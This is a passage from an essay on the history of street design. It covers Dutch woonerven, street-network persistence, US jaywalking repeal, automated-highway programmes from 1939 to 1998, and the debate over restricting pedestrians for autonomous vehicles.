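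Many residents also opposed the plans once they saw what a woonerf looked like. They worried about parking, house prices and the loss of sidewalks. In Eindhoven the quarrel between neighbours grew so bitter that a newspaper compared it to the conflict in Northern Ireland. Projects there and in Rijswijk went ahead because the national government paid generously, but both finished two years late. Residents who parked on the street had replaced car dealers and motoring clubs as the main defenders of space for cars.

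Average speeds in woonerven in several cities fell to between 13 and 25 km/h, lower than on traditional streets. In Helmond, neighbourhoods with woonerven had 40 percent fewer accidents than other neighbourhoods over three years, although the neighbourhoods may already have differed beforehand. Residents liked the greenery and quiet, but in the Eindhoven and Rijswijk projects, nearly half of those living in woonerven thought their streets had become more dangerous. Their concern was reasonable, because even 13 km/h is more than twice as fast as most people walk, and they no longer had a separate sidewalk.

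The government legalised a 30 km/h limit in 1983 and let municipalities apply it to whole zones from 1984, with signs only at the entrances. These streets kept their sidewalks and cost much less to build and maintain than woonerven. In a study of thirteen trial zones, two-thirds of residents preferred a 30 km/h street with sidewalks, and one-fifth preferred a woonerf. Between 1992 and 1996 the number of woonerven fell by 40 percent, to 3,955, as municipalities turned many of them into 30 km/h streets.

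On several thousand streets, the woonerf had given pedestrians back the right to the whole roadway, which the jaywalking laws had taken away. Dutch municipalities then partly reversed the change. Slower traffic lasted better than the pedestrian's right to the roadway, which campaigners still defend. A Dutch safety association found in 2005 that parents let children play outside alone more than a year earlier in woonerven than in 30 km/h zones, though parents who value unsupervised play may be more likely to choose such a street.

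### How far the Dutch reversal went

Before the 1970s the Netherlands had separate cycle paths beside many main roads but few inside its cities. The Cyclists' Union, founded in 1975, asked ordinary cyclists where they had trouble and passed the answers to city engineers in "bottleneck memoranda". Paying for solutions took longer. In Haarlemmermeer, cars regularly forced cyclists off narrow roads into the water, and in 1978 schoolchildren there gave the town hall a petition and a bicycle they had dredged from a canal. The municipality promised a plan for cycle paths but could not afford to build them. The next year the whole province of Noord-Holland received 2.5 million guilders in cycling subsidies to divide among its municipalities.

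Cycle routes still cost a significant amount. In 2008 Enschede began a regional programme for a cycling highway 60 kilometres long and 4 metres wide, at a projected cost of 45 million euros, or about 750,000 euros per kilometre.

Road deaths have since fallen to around 600 a year, according to the campaign site Dutch Reach, less than a fifth of the 1971 total. Cars and emergency medicine also improved, so street design explains only part of the fall. Dekker reports that cyclist deaths have not fallen further in the past twenty years. The distance people cycled rose by 9 percent between 2004 and 2014, but only in urban areas, while car trips in the countryside grew longer.

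The Dutch also started from an unusually good position. Cycling still had a share of 20 to 25 percent in most Dutch cities at its lowest point, around 1970. Bicycle sales nearly doubled between 1963 and 1973, to more than a million a year, which was still over twice the number of cars sold. People could also combine cycling with the train, and the national railway added 110 stations between 1960 and 1990. In Dekker's account, the main change in the 1970s was that cycling stopped declining. The Netherlands therefore shows that a country could avoid full dependence on cars, but it is much weaker evidence that a country could escape that dependence once almost everyone had to drive.

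Dekker also thinks that cars still fundamentally have priority, with cyclists fitted into margins that are wider and more comfortable than elsewhere. Total car travel kept growing after the protests, and the motorways stayed. Between Rotterdam and The Hague, for example, people could make more of their trips by electric bicycle if there were enough bridges and tunnels across a motorway. These crossings are a cost of the motorway that its original budget would not have included, the kind of expense David wanted historians to count.

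### Street networks and vanished streetcars

The Dutch changed the surface and use of existing streets much more than the pattern those streets formed. US research suggests why the pattern is harder to change. *A century of sprawl in the United States* (Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball, 2015) reconstructed when streets were built from 1920 to 2012 and measured how well they connected. One measure is the average number of streets that meet at each junction, with a crossroads scoring 4, a T-junction 3 and a dead end 1. A perfect grid averages 4. A road with five dead-end streets branching off it averages 2, because it has five T-junctions and five dead ends.

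Sprawl, meaning poorly connected streets, began well before most people owned a car. According to The Durango Herald, it increased in new construction until 1994 and then fell by about 9 percent, a pattern that Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball traced in more than 200 counties. But they found that places built with poorly connected streets tended to stay that way, even as their networks grew.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a county has 10,000 junctions with an average score of 2.8. If developers add 1,000 more in a perfect grid, the average rises only to 2.9, and the old districts are no better connected than before. McGill University, where Barrington-Leigh works, also says that a grid leaves room for denser building later, while a district full of dead ends will be almost impossible to make denser as its population grows.

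The study's evidence that street patterns persist is stronger than its explanation of why. Hills, incomes and buyers' tastes also persist, and any of them could keep producing the same kind of street. Connectivity rose most in places with policies to encourage grids, which the researchers call "suggestive evidence" that local government matters. But residents of those places may already have wanted connected streets.

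Los Angeles offers a better way to separate the effects of history from those of current needs, because the streetcars that shaped it are gone. They dominated transport there from the 1890s to the early 1910s, and the last one stopped running in 1963. In *Vestiges of Transit*, Brooks and Lutz (2019) compared the old routes with modern land use, property by property. They found that density still follows the old lines, and that the lines' influence has not faded in the sixty years or so since the streetcars disappeared. If cities adapted quickly to new transport, land beside the old lines should gradually have come to resemble land farther away.

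A streetcar line made it quicker to get downtown, which raised the value of nearby land and encouraged people to build more on it. Zócalo Public Square's *Long Dead Streetcars Still Shape L.A. Neighborhoods* describes the result near Westwood and Santa Monica boulevards, where shops line the main streets and apartment blocks stand behind them. Brooks and Lutz identify land-use regulation as one reason this pattern lasted. Rules that allowed more apartments beside a line matched what was already built there, and they continued to guide builders after the line closed.

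This is unusually good evidence of a self-reinforcing mechanism, though companies may have laid track where people would have wanted to live anyway. It also suggests that cars did not remake everything, since half a century of driving did not erase the pattern streetcars had left in the most car-friendly big city in America. Land use seems to preserve the pattern set by whichever form of transport came first, which in the postwar suburbs was the car.

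### Repealing the jaywalking laws

Rules about where people may cross have been much easier to change. Kansas City removed jaywalking from its code in May 2021, more than a century after it began enforcing its ordinance. Streetsblog's *These U.S. Communities Are Making Safety Progress After Jaywalking Reform* (2022) says this was part of a wider effort to end racially biased police stops. Virginia had relaxed its law in late 2020. UC ITS's *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Decriminalizing Jaywalking on California Streets* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in California in 2021, though he agreed that police used minor traffic offences as a pretext to stop people of colour. California's Freedom to Walk Act took effect in January 2023.

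New York's city council passed the broadest of these changes in September 2024, and it became law after the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 98 of 2024*, 2024). People there may now cross a roadway at any point and against the signal (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 346*, 2024).

The reforms came more from concern about policing than from a wish to give the roadway back to pedestrians. New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior* reports that police issued only 867 jaywalking summonses in 2024, fewer than one for every 9,000 residents, and that 93 percent went to Black or Hispanic people. Ten precincts accounted for more than half of the summonses. Five precincts were in the top quarter for summonses but the bottom quarter for crashes involving pedestrians, so police were evidently not concentrating on the most dangerous places.

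California's law is narrower. Police may still stop someone if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision, and LAist points out that the law does not technically decriminalise jaywalking. *Pedestrian Mobilities at the Crossroads* argues that it reforms enforcement but does not challenge a transport system built around cars. New York has dropped its $250 fine, but a pedestrian who causes an accident by jaywalking can still be sued, according to West Side Spirit's *Jaywalking to Be Fully Decriminalized in NYC* (2025). Norton thought liability was part of the reason for the original Kansas City ordinance.

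No good evaluation yet exists of how these jaywalking reforms affected safety. Pedestrian deaths and injuries in Virginia were about normal in 2021, and Streetsblog's *NYPD's Precision Policing of Jaywalking Doesn't Add Up* (2024) reports no measurable effect there. The New York City Council found no clear increase in crashes in Denver or Virginia Beach after similar reforms. Must Read Alaska's *Anchorage pedestrian deaths spiked 150% after Assembly ends jaywalking as an offense* makes the opposite case. The site counts 15 deaths in 2024, which implies about 6 in the period it used for comparison. That is a large increase for one city, but an unusually safe earlier period would exaggerate it, and the site doesn't compare Anchorage with anywhere else.

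California should eventually provide better evidence. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) analysed police stops from 2018 to 2022 and pedestrian injuries and deaths from 2009 to 2022. It found that police disproportionately stopped Black pedestrians, and suggested that wide main roads with few crosswalks encourage people to cross between junctions. But its data end just before the new law took effect. The state's highway patrol must report on the law's safety effects by January 1, 2028 (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023).

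Any such evaluation must allow for national trends. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, projected a 7 percent fall in American pedestrian deaths for 2025, the first year of New York's new rules. A city whose deaths fell from 100 to 93 that year would only have matched the projected national decline. So few people were ticketed before repeal that it can hardly have changed how most people crossed. So far there is little sign that it made walking more dangerous, and little reason to expect that it made walking safer.

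Changing the signals can do more, also at low cost. Many cities now give pedestrians a head start of several seconds before cars on the same street get a green light, which helps protect them from turning cars. At 3.5 feet per second, a seven-second head start gets someone about 25 feet into the roadway, past two 12-foot lanes, before the first car can turn. Columbia Mailman School's *New York City Intersections See One-Third Fewer Pedestrian Injuries* reports that reduction at intersections with these signals. The seven seconds take up less than 8 percent of a 90-second signal cycle.

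### The four tests, layer by layer

The first test, that rival outcomes were possible, is easier to pass for the period after 1970 than for 1930. Dutch car use eventually reached about the same level as elsewhere, yet cycling remained far more common, so cars and wealth alone did not determine how streets were designed. The possible outcomes were still limited. Even the Dutch let pedestrians use the whole roadway only on some residential streets, and they later ended this on many of them.

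Motordom's campaign was decisive in changing the rules, which meets the second test. It was not decisive in shaping the street network, because poorly connected streets were spreading before most people drove. The suburban standards of the 1930s and later are a better candidate for meeting the test on the network, and they strengthened a trend that had already begun.

The Los Angeles study is the strongest evidence on the third test, self-reinforcement, because it identifies a mechanism and measures an effect that outlasted its cause. A similar process helped Dutch cyclists. So many people still cycled that politicians had a reason to pay for paths, and the paths kept more people cycling.

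The cost of switching, the fourth test, depends on which layer of the street a city wants to change:

| Layer | What a change requires | Locked in? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about crossing | A vote | No |
| Signal timing and paint | Staff time, permission and some delay to drivers | No, though standards slow it down |
| Curbs and parking | Repaving, replacement parking and a fight with some residents | Partly |
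| Street networks | Land for new links through built-up blocks | Yes |
| Land use | New zoning, then decades of rebuilding | Yes |
| Motorways | Removal, or bridges and tunnels to get across them | Probably |

The jaywalking laws are the clearest case of something that seemed locked in but wasn't. They lasted a century in Kansas City because few people had a strong reason to repeal them, and they were repealed quickly once somebody did. Street networks and land use are harder to change because a council also needs the land and buildings of thousands of owners.

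A city can make dead-end streets easier to walk without rebuilding them by adding footpaths between them, like those at Radburn. These paths do little to raise the district's density, however, and they require strips of land that someone already owns. Changing course early also helps. The Dutch began to protect urban cycling while about a fifth of transport in most of their cities was still by bicycle, so their new paths had users from the first day. A city that waits until homes, schools and shops are all a long drive apart can build the same paths for a similar price, but they will lead to very few places people can reach by bicycle.

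## Self-driving cars planned around special roads, 1939 to 1998

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors (GM) exhibited Futurama, Norman Bel Geddes's vast model of America as it might look in 1960. Visitors in moving chairs looked down on motorways where cars took curves at up to 50 miles per hour and kept a safe distance by "automatic radio control", according to *The Dream of an Automated Highway* in Public Roads. In the model's cities, people walked on walkways above the traffic. The exhibit attracted 28,000 people a day, according to the Wilson Center.

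Futurama shows what a large carmaker thought self-driving cars would need, though it offered no evidence that radio control would work. NYC Urbanism's *Futurama, City of 1960* quotes the exhibit's call for cities "replanned around a highly developed modern traffic system". GM imagined automatic cars in a city that had already moved pedestrians out of their way. The engineers who took up the idea after the Second World War also started with the road.

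### Steering by a buried wire

The electronics company RCA announced a laboratory version of an automatic road in 1953. Zworykin and Flory explain its steering system in *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*. A cable under the centre of the lane carried a high-frequency current, and a coil on each side of the car picked up the signal. The two coils' signals cancelled out when the car was centred. If it drifted, one signal grew stronger and the other weaker, and the difference operated the power steering.

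Suppose the coils are 2 feet either side of the car's centre, and the signal's strength is inversely proportional to distance. If the car drifts 6 inches to the right, the left coil is 1.5 feet from the cable and the right coil 2.5 feet, so the left signal is about 1.7 times as strong. The car steers left until the two signals are equal.

A second system kept cars apart. Wire loops in the road detected every passing car, including those with no special equipment. Antennas in the road then sent a radio signal that trailed behind the car, and an equipped car that came too close picked it up and slowed down.

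Nebraska's roads department built a 300-foot test section at a new intersection in Lincoln. On October 10, 1957, 83 people watched an RCA driver follow the cable with the windshield blacked out, according to SPIE's *Hands off the wheel*. The driver steered by hand, watching a needle that showed which way the car had drifted, so the test demonstrated the guidance signal but not automatic steering. In January 1958, GM buried a cable at its Technical Center for a test car that did have automatic steering, according to Conklin Systems' *Flight of the Firebirds*. InfoStory's *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016) reports that about two years later, reporters saw cars drive themselves around RCA's track in Princeton, New Jersey.

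RCA put as much of the equipment as it could in the road, where highway staff could maintain it. Zworykin and Flory knew that nobody could convert thousands of miles of road and tens of millions of cars at once, so they wanted each stage to be useful by itself and to work among ordinary cars. At Lincoln, for example, four of the detectors operated the intersection's ordinary traffic signal. But a detector at an intersection can't steer a car between intersections, so a state could adopt the useful early stages without getting much closer to automatic driving.

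In *Comments on an Electronic Highway*, written in the early 1960s, RCA's vice-president for research, Brown, blamed slow progress on the amount of ordinary road and the number of unequipped cars already in use. Brown proposed equipping five miles of a public highway as a test and expected the equipment to cost a small fraction of the price of the road. The Henry Ford, a museum with some of RCA's papers, says the system was too expensive for practical use. Both could be right, since equipment that costs little compared with a new road can still be expensive to add to every old one.

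In October 1961 a newspaper comic strip reported that a 100-mile test route might open by 1964 and major systems by 1975, according to Gizmodo's *Closer Than We Think! Magic Beam Highway*. Congress was still asking for the first automated road thirty years later.

### The programme of the 1990s

The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 required the Department of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle, with a goal of having the "first fully automated roadway or an automated test track" running by 1997. The Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998) reports that in 1994 the department chose a consortium led by GM. The consortium's nine core members included the state of California, Carnegie Mellon University, Lockheed Martin and Berkeley's PATH research programme. The department planned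 to spend about $20 million a year for seven years and wanted a tested prototype by 2002.

The programme considered only freeway-type roads. Some of its designs had fences or barriers to keep out ordinary cars, debris and animals. Pedestrians were barely an issue, because freeways had excluded them long before. The automated highway therefore depended on a separation from pedestrians that governments had already paid for when they built freeways for human drivers.

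The consortium held its public demonstration on August 7–10, 1997, on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15 near San Diego. Concrete barriers separated these lanes from other traffic. The main change to the road was several thousand magnets in the pavement. California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* gives their spacing as 4 feet, or 1,320 magnets per mile of lane. Sensors under a car's bumpers measured the magnetic field, and a computer steered the car to within three inches of the centre. Engineers could also encode information, such as the shape of the road ahead, by varying which pole of each magnet faced up. Unlike RCA's cable, the magnets needed no electricity, and they worked in rain and snow.

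Eight Buicks followed the magnets in a platoon, a group of cars driving close together. They kept 21 feet apart at all speeds up to full highway speed. Each car measured the distance to the next by radar and received radio updates 50 times a second on the speed and acceleration of other cars.

Other teams at San Diego needed fewer changes to the road. Carnegie Mellon and Houston's transit authority showed a bus and cars that relied on their own sensors. Toyota showed how driver aids such as lane warnings could develop into full automation. These approaches offered an alternative to rebuilding roads, but they could not provide the programme's main attraction, which was greater road capacity.

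### Why platoons needed their own lane

The number of vehicles a lane can carry per hour is their speed divided by the length of road each one occupies. In a platoon, most cars have only a short gap in front of them, and the whole group shares one long safety gap. For platoons of N cars, each L metres long, with gaps of g metres within a platoon and G metres between platoons:

vehicles per hour = vN / (NL + (N − 1)g + G)

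Here v is the speed in metres per hour. PATH used 65 miles per hour, or about 104,600 metres per hour, with platoons of eight cars, gaps of 6.5 metres between cars and 60 metres between platoons. If each car is 5 metres long, a platoon and its safety gap take up 145.5 metres, and the lane carries about 5,750 cars an hour. PATH's figure was about 5,700, which it cut by a quarter to allow for cars joining and leaving. That left 4,300, compared with about 2,000 for human drivers.

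PATH hoped eventually to reduce the gaps to under 2 metres. The formula shows how much depends on the size of the group:

| Cars in a platoon | Gap between them | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1,600 |
| 8 | 6.5 m | 5,750 |
| 8 | 2 m | 7,300 |
| 20 | 2 m | 10,600 |

An automated car travelling alone with a 60-metre safety gap takes up more road than a human-driven car, because people follow more closely than that. Automation alone therefore does not guarantee extra capacity. In the consortium's models, which gave similar results, a dedicated lane carried 2,300 to 11,000 vehicles an hour with platoons and 1,500 to 5,000 with automated cars travelling singly. The models left out trucks and intermediate entrances and exits.

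Automated cars showed little potential to increase road capacity in mixed traffic. An automated car can safely follow closely only behind another automated car. If one car in ten is automated and these cars are scattered at random, only one car in a hundred is an automated car directly behind another. A lane reserved for automated cars puts them together, so they can follow each other closely.

If an automated lane brought 4,300 cars an hour into a city instead of 2,000, the streets at its exits would also have to absorb the extra 2,300. That is more than one lane can carry at a two-second headway, even without traffic signals. The automated highway would have affected pedestrians on these streets. Early studies for the programme accepted that streets near the exits might need new layouts and signal timings.

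The potential safety benefit was more modest. The early studies estimated that automation could prevent 26 to 85 percent of crashes on urban interstates, but those roads had only about 5 percent of the country's fatal crashes. Even an 85 percent cut in fatal crashes there would have reduced the national total by about 4 percent.

### Why nobody went first

Tsao (1996), who worked on the programme at PATH, called the central difficulty a "chicken-and-egg phenomenon" in *Constraints on Initial AHS Deployment*. Drivers would not buy the equipment while few roads supported it, and demand would be too low to justify converting roads quickly while few cars had it.

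Suppose the equipment costs $3,000 and would be worth $6,000 to a driver if every freeway had an automated lane, or $3,000 if half of them did. Nobody would buy it until at least half the freeways had one. Suppose also that a state gains from converting a lane only once 30 percent of cars can use it. Starting with no equipped cars and no automated lanes, drivers wouldn't buy the equipment and the state wouldn't convert any lanes. Once both thresholds were passed, each new lane would make the equipment worth more, and each new buyer would strengthen the case for another lane.

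These are increasing returns, and they resemble the link between typists and typewriters in David's account of QWERTY. Ordinary cars and roads had the early lead. Sweden had overcome a similar problem by making everyone switch sides of the road on the same morning, but any Swedish car could already drive on the right. An American government would have had to get millions of people to buy new equipment.

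Tsao's solution was to start with shuttle vans running between two busy places in an existing carpool lane. A professional driver would supervise on the freeway and drive the rest of the way. The operator could spread the cost over many passengers and would need only one equipped route. By the summer of 1997 the consortium had also turned to similar early uses, including express buses, snowplows and truck convoys, but its funding was about to end.

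Money and liability made it harder for anyone to go first. The consortium argued that an automated lane would cost about as much as a carpool lane and carry twice the traffic of an ordinary one, which would be good value once enough cars were equipped to use it. But the lane would have opened nearly empty beside crowded ones, and state officials doubted they could defend that politically. Carmakers and insurers worried about lawsuits. Drivers mostly sued each other after crashes, but if a computer and the road controlled the car, the companies and agencies that built them could be liable.

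The department announced in December 1997 that it would end its funding by September 30, 1998. It was short of research money and wanted to concentrate on safety devices that carmakers could sell sooner, such as collision warnings. The Transportation Research Board's review committee agreed with the decision. It thought that seven years was far too short to settle on a national system, and that the consortium could not judge automated highways objectively while promoting them. For example, the consortium reported that land-use experts expected automated highways to have little effect on how cities grew, but the committee found no such consensus in the draft report of the experts' workshop.

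The coordination problem was therefore only one reason the programme ended, though it would probably have stopped a better-run programme too. It also does not prove that the country missed something valuable. The committee's members disagreed about whether full automation would ever greatly improve safety or capacity, and environmental groups feared that extra capacity would bring extra driving, as McClintock had argued about wider streets in 1925. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, a third-degree case would require evidence that the automated highway was worth its full cost and that someone had a feasible way to achieve it.

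### Cars that carried their own sensors

The next advances came from competitions on courses with no guidance equipment built into the road. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize in 2004 for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver. None got further than about 7 miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car won.

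Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers from these contests, and tested its cars on public roads in California. The cars used a laser scanner to measure the distance to everything around them. They worked out where they were by comparing these measurements with a detailed map made on earlier drives, and used their sensors to find cars and people that were not on the map. The map provided much of the guidance that RCA had got from a cable and PATH from magnets.

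This largely removed the chicken-and-egg problem. A car with its own sensors can be useful even if it is the only one in the city and the city has changed nothing. The map is still a kind of infrastructure, because somebody has to make it and update it when the street changes. But one company can pay for it and use it for a whole fleet, without waiting for a highway department. *Deployment Path Analysis for Cooperative ITS Systems* (Shladover, 2009) still described deployment as a significant obstacle for systems that need equipment in both vehicles and roads.

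Self-driving cars therefore do not need a rebuilt road to get started, as GM, RCA and Congress had all assumed they would, but they can still benefit from one. The platoon formula is the same whether a car follows magnets or a map, so grouping equipped cars together still has advantages. *Vision of Automated Highways*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), expects the first automated vehicles to use existing roads without extensive changes, but suggests that they could gather in designated lanes to benefit from driving close together. On-board sensing also does not make a busy crossing easier to drive through. So a company whose cars already work on ordinary streets can still have good reasons to ask for a reserved lane or a barrier, but a city can refuse without keeping the cars off the road.

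## Whether people on foot will have to be kept away from autonomous vehicles, 2016 to 2026

People have made two arguments for keeping pedestrians out of the way of AVs. One is that AVs will avoid pedestrians so reliably that people will walk in front of them whenever they like and bring traffic to a halt. The other is that AVs will not respond well to unpredictable behavior, so people should learn to be more predictable. If AVs get better at avoiding pedestrians, the second argument weakens, but the first gets stronger because stepping in front of a car becomes more tempting.

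### A game of chicken at the curb

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies this game to crossing the road. Pedestrians today usually give way, even where they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver. They also can't be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention. An AV that reliably stops for people removes that doubt, so pedestrians can cross when they like and the car has to wait.

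Some illustrative numbers show how sharply behaviour could change. Suppose that crossing now instead of waiting is worth 1 to a pedestrian, and that a collision would cost 10,000. Let p be the chance that the approaching car fails to yield, and assume that it then hits the pedestrian. On average, crossing now is worth:

1 − 10,000p

Crossing has a positive value for the pedestrian when p, the chance that the vehicle fails to yield, is below 1 in 10,000. If human drivers fail to yield 1 time in 1,000, crossing in front of one is worth −9, so the pedestrian waits. If an AV fails 1 time in 100,000, crossing is worth 0.9, so a pedestrian with the same preferences goes.

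When people drive, p depends on local habits. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* points out that residents of Rome cross busy streets calmly while tourists hesitate, because residents know what drivers will do. Where pedestrians always wait, drivers stop expecting anyone to step out, which makes stepping out more dangerous. A similar feedback loop helped to clear pedestrians from American roads in the 1920s. An AV that yields everywhere would break this loop, because its behaviour would not depend on local pedestrians' habits.

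The model has two important limits. One is that pedestrians have to know which cars are AVs, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. Suppose they can't tell, and a share s of the traffic is automated. With the figures above, the average chance that a car fails to yield is:

(1 − s)/1,000 + s/100,000

This falls below 1 in 10,000 only when s is above 91 percent, so AVs that look like other cars could make up most of the traffic before pedestrians gain by stepping out. If pedestrians can tell AVs apart by their appearance, they can take advantage of the first one in the city.

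The other limit is physical. Paul Newman, who co-founded the self-driving software company Oxbotica, complained to the Los Angeles Times (2018) that "sometimes people seem to think Newton's laws no longer apply". A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at half the acceleration of gravity needs about 41 feet to stop from 20 miles per hour, and about 136 feet from 40. Someone who steps out closer than that is in danger however good the computer is. The game therefore describes slow city streets much better than fast suburban roads.

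### How much pedestrians could slow traffic

If cars always stop for pedestrians, the effect on traffic depends mostly on how many people cross. A person walking at 3.5 feet per second takes 8.6 seconds to cross a 30-foot roadway. If people arrive at random at one crossing point, at a rate of λ per second, and each takes T seconds to cross, the share of time when nobody is in the roadway is e^(−λT).

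| People crossing per hour | Time when the roadway is clear |
|---|---|
| 120 | 75% |
| 600 | 24% |
| 1,200 | 6% |

Even these figures overstate how easily cars could get through, because many of the clear periods would be too short to use. But people often cross in groups, and some would wave a waiting car through. The delay would be small on a quiet street, but on a busy shopping street cars could hardly move.

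A traffic signal avoids this by making people cross together. If it gave pedestrians half of each cycle, cars would have the other half whether 600 people crossed or 1,200. So a city worried about gridlock could add more signals, which make people and cars take turns, before building any fences.

Millard-Ball describes three futures. In one, pedestrians dominate city centres, AVs drive slowly there, and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In another, the city protects traffic speeds with fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. In the third, AVs are so slow in towns that people prefer to keep driving themselves. *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study* (Huseyin, 2016) reports his view that none of the three might prevail completely, and HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* quotes his caution that the model is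 "certainly not a prediction". He also thought streets like the Dutch woonerf would become more feasible if most vehicles were AVs. The Dutch had trouble getting drivers there to slow to walking pace, but manufacturers could program AVs to do so.

One way to protect traffic speeds is to fence the street, which stops people crossing but also stops them getting in and out of cars. Robotaxis need to reach the curb wherever a passenger is waiting, and buses and delivery vans need curb access too, so a fenced street would need many gaps or a few fixed pick-up points. Fences therefore suit robotaxis less well than they suited the urban motorways of the 1960s, where nobody stopped to get in or out.

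Fines work only if people expect to get caught. Suppose crossing illegally saves a pedestrian a wait worth 25 cents, and the fine is $250, as it was in New York. The fine then deters crossing only if the chance of paying it is above 1 in 1,000 per crossing. New York's police issued so few summonses in 2024 that the chance was far lower. If pedestrians no longer feared being hit, a city would need far more enforcement for fines to deter them instead.

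A CNN report quoted in Streetsblog Denver's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”* suggested that facial recognition in AVs could identify people who block them, though CNN added that this "raises its own tricky issues". *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reports that General Motors has patented a system for dealing with people who deliberately obstruct an AV. Depending on the risk, the car could give warnings, take another route or notify the authorities. The patent shows that a large carmaker has considered the problem, though the company may not intend to use the system.

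A company could also make its cars less cautious. To restore the old balance through danger alone, it would have to make pedestrians believe that the car might really hit them, which no company could openly do. A milder option is to edge forward in a crowd, which can persuade people to leave a gap. Liability limits how far a company will go. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, reports that Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions involving their AVs, which gives them a strong reason to avoid any contact. In Millard-Ball's future of fences and fines, the law would put most of the liability on pedestrians who broke the rules, much as early jaywalking ordinances helped drivers shift liability to pedestrians. Companies would then risk less by driving assertively.

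### Asking people to adapt

The demand that pedestrians become more predictable attracted attention in 2018. That March, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. According to a preliminary federal report, the car's sensors had detected her, but its software treated the data as a probable false alarm.

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI, told the Los Angeles Times that his message to people was "Please be lawful and please be considerate". He argued that people had always adapted to new kinds of transport, for example by learning not to stand on railway tracks and to drive carefully near school buses because children might run out. Ng made a related argument in an earlier *Wired* essay about changing roads and attitudes, though the blog post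 *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* says the press exaggerated how much he wanted to change the roads.

Ng's most controversial remarks came from an interview with *The Verge*. Asked whether an AV could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick, he said he thought many AVs could at a crosswalk, but that companies should work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" rather than build AI to solve the pogo-stick problem.

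In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks hoped that Ng had not really said this. He objected that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end traffic deaths, but that the cars would now do this only if everybody else changed. He added that if governments could change behaviour by asking, they could end drunk driving today. He also thought the comparison with trains supported the opposite conclusion. Driverless trains usually run behind glass walls or on tracks that nobody can reach, because their operators don't rely on people to keep clear. When a reader mentioned London's Docklands Light Railway, which has open platforms, Brooks replied that a member of staff travels on every train.

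Gary Marcus, a psychologist who studies human and artificial intelligence, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that if self-driving cars were safe only when completely separated from pedestrians and human drivers, the technology already existed in the form of trains.

Ng was right that people have adapted to new vehicles before. But American pedestrians in the 1920s had a strong reason to adapt, because drivers often didn't stop for them. A careful AV removes most of that danger, so an appeal for good behaviour would have to work with little fear of being hit to reinforce it.

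Others also wanted to educate the public. Maya Pindeus, whose London company modelled pedestrian behaviour for AV makers, compared such education with German and Austrian campaigns of the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths in Germany fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, but cars, roads and medical care also improved over that period, so the fall is weak evidence that the campaigns worked.

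Uber and Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, both told the newspaper that they aimed to build cars for the world as it is, without relying on people to change their behaviour. Their statements matter more for street design than Ng's comments, because these companies expected to put cars on the road. They also had an obvious reason to say so, since a car had killed a pedestrian a few months earlier.

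### The gates at the corner

The best-known proposal to physically restrict pedestrians appeared in a *New York Times* article, *How Jaywalking Could Jam Up the Era of Self-Driving Cars* (Taub, 2019). Taub warned that jaywalking could bring traffic to a halt if New Yorkers knew that no car would ever run them over. He reported that an unnamed automotive industry official had suggested gates at each corner that would open periodically to let people cross.

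Taub thought the gates were about as likely as "never-late subways", but the reaction was fierce. Streetsblog USA's *Autonomous Car Industry’s Frightening Vision for Cities* described pedestrians waiting in "gated pens" and attributed the idea to car companies in general. Gizmodo quoted Taub's doubts but was still appalled, telling the industry, "Maybe the problem isn't us, but you." Both treated the gates as a sign of how the industry thinks, though the evidence was one anonymous suggestion in Taub's article. Gates at corners wouldn't stop people from crossing mid-block, so the city would also need a fence along the curb.

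City transport officials had already proposed the reverse. According to The Truth About Cars' *Will Robot Cars Make Jaywalking Legal?* (2017), a NACTO report suggested letting people cross anywhere and usually limiting AVs to 20 miles per hour. The website objected that journeys would take longer and that sensors would sometimes fail. Both objections are fair, although a lower speed also makes a sensor failure less deadly. Both proposals use the same technology, so the choice between them seems to depend largely on whether a city wants to save time for pedestrians or for passengers.

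In *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens*, Tranter (2025) warned that although Britain was unlikely to outlaw jaywalking, nothing would prevent "the gradual restriction of pedestrian movement through street design". Tranter, a former cycling and walking commissioner for the West Midlands, was responding in *The Guardian* to government plans to speed up trials of driverless vehicles. One of the companies involved had remarked that London had "seven times more jaywalkers than San Francisco", and Tranter thought companies would be tempted to remove whatever got in their way. The government had a reason to help the companies, because it expected AVs to add £42 billion to the economy by 2035.

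British history makes this plausible, since drivers there got most of the roadway without such a law. However, Tranter does not name any street that an authority had altered for AVs. The remark about jaywalkers shows that the company saw pedestrians as a difficulty, but a company might deal with that by improving its software.

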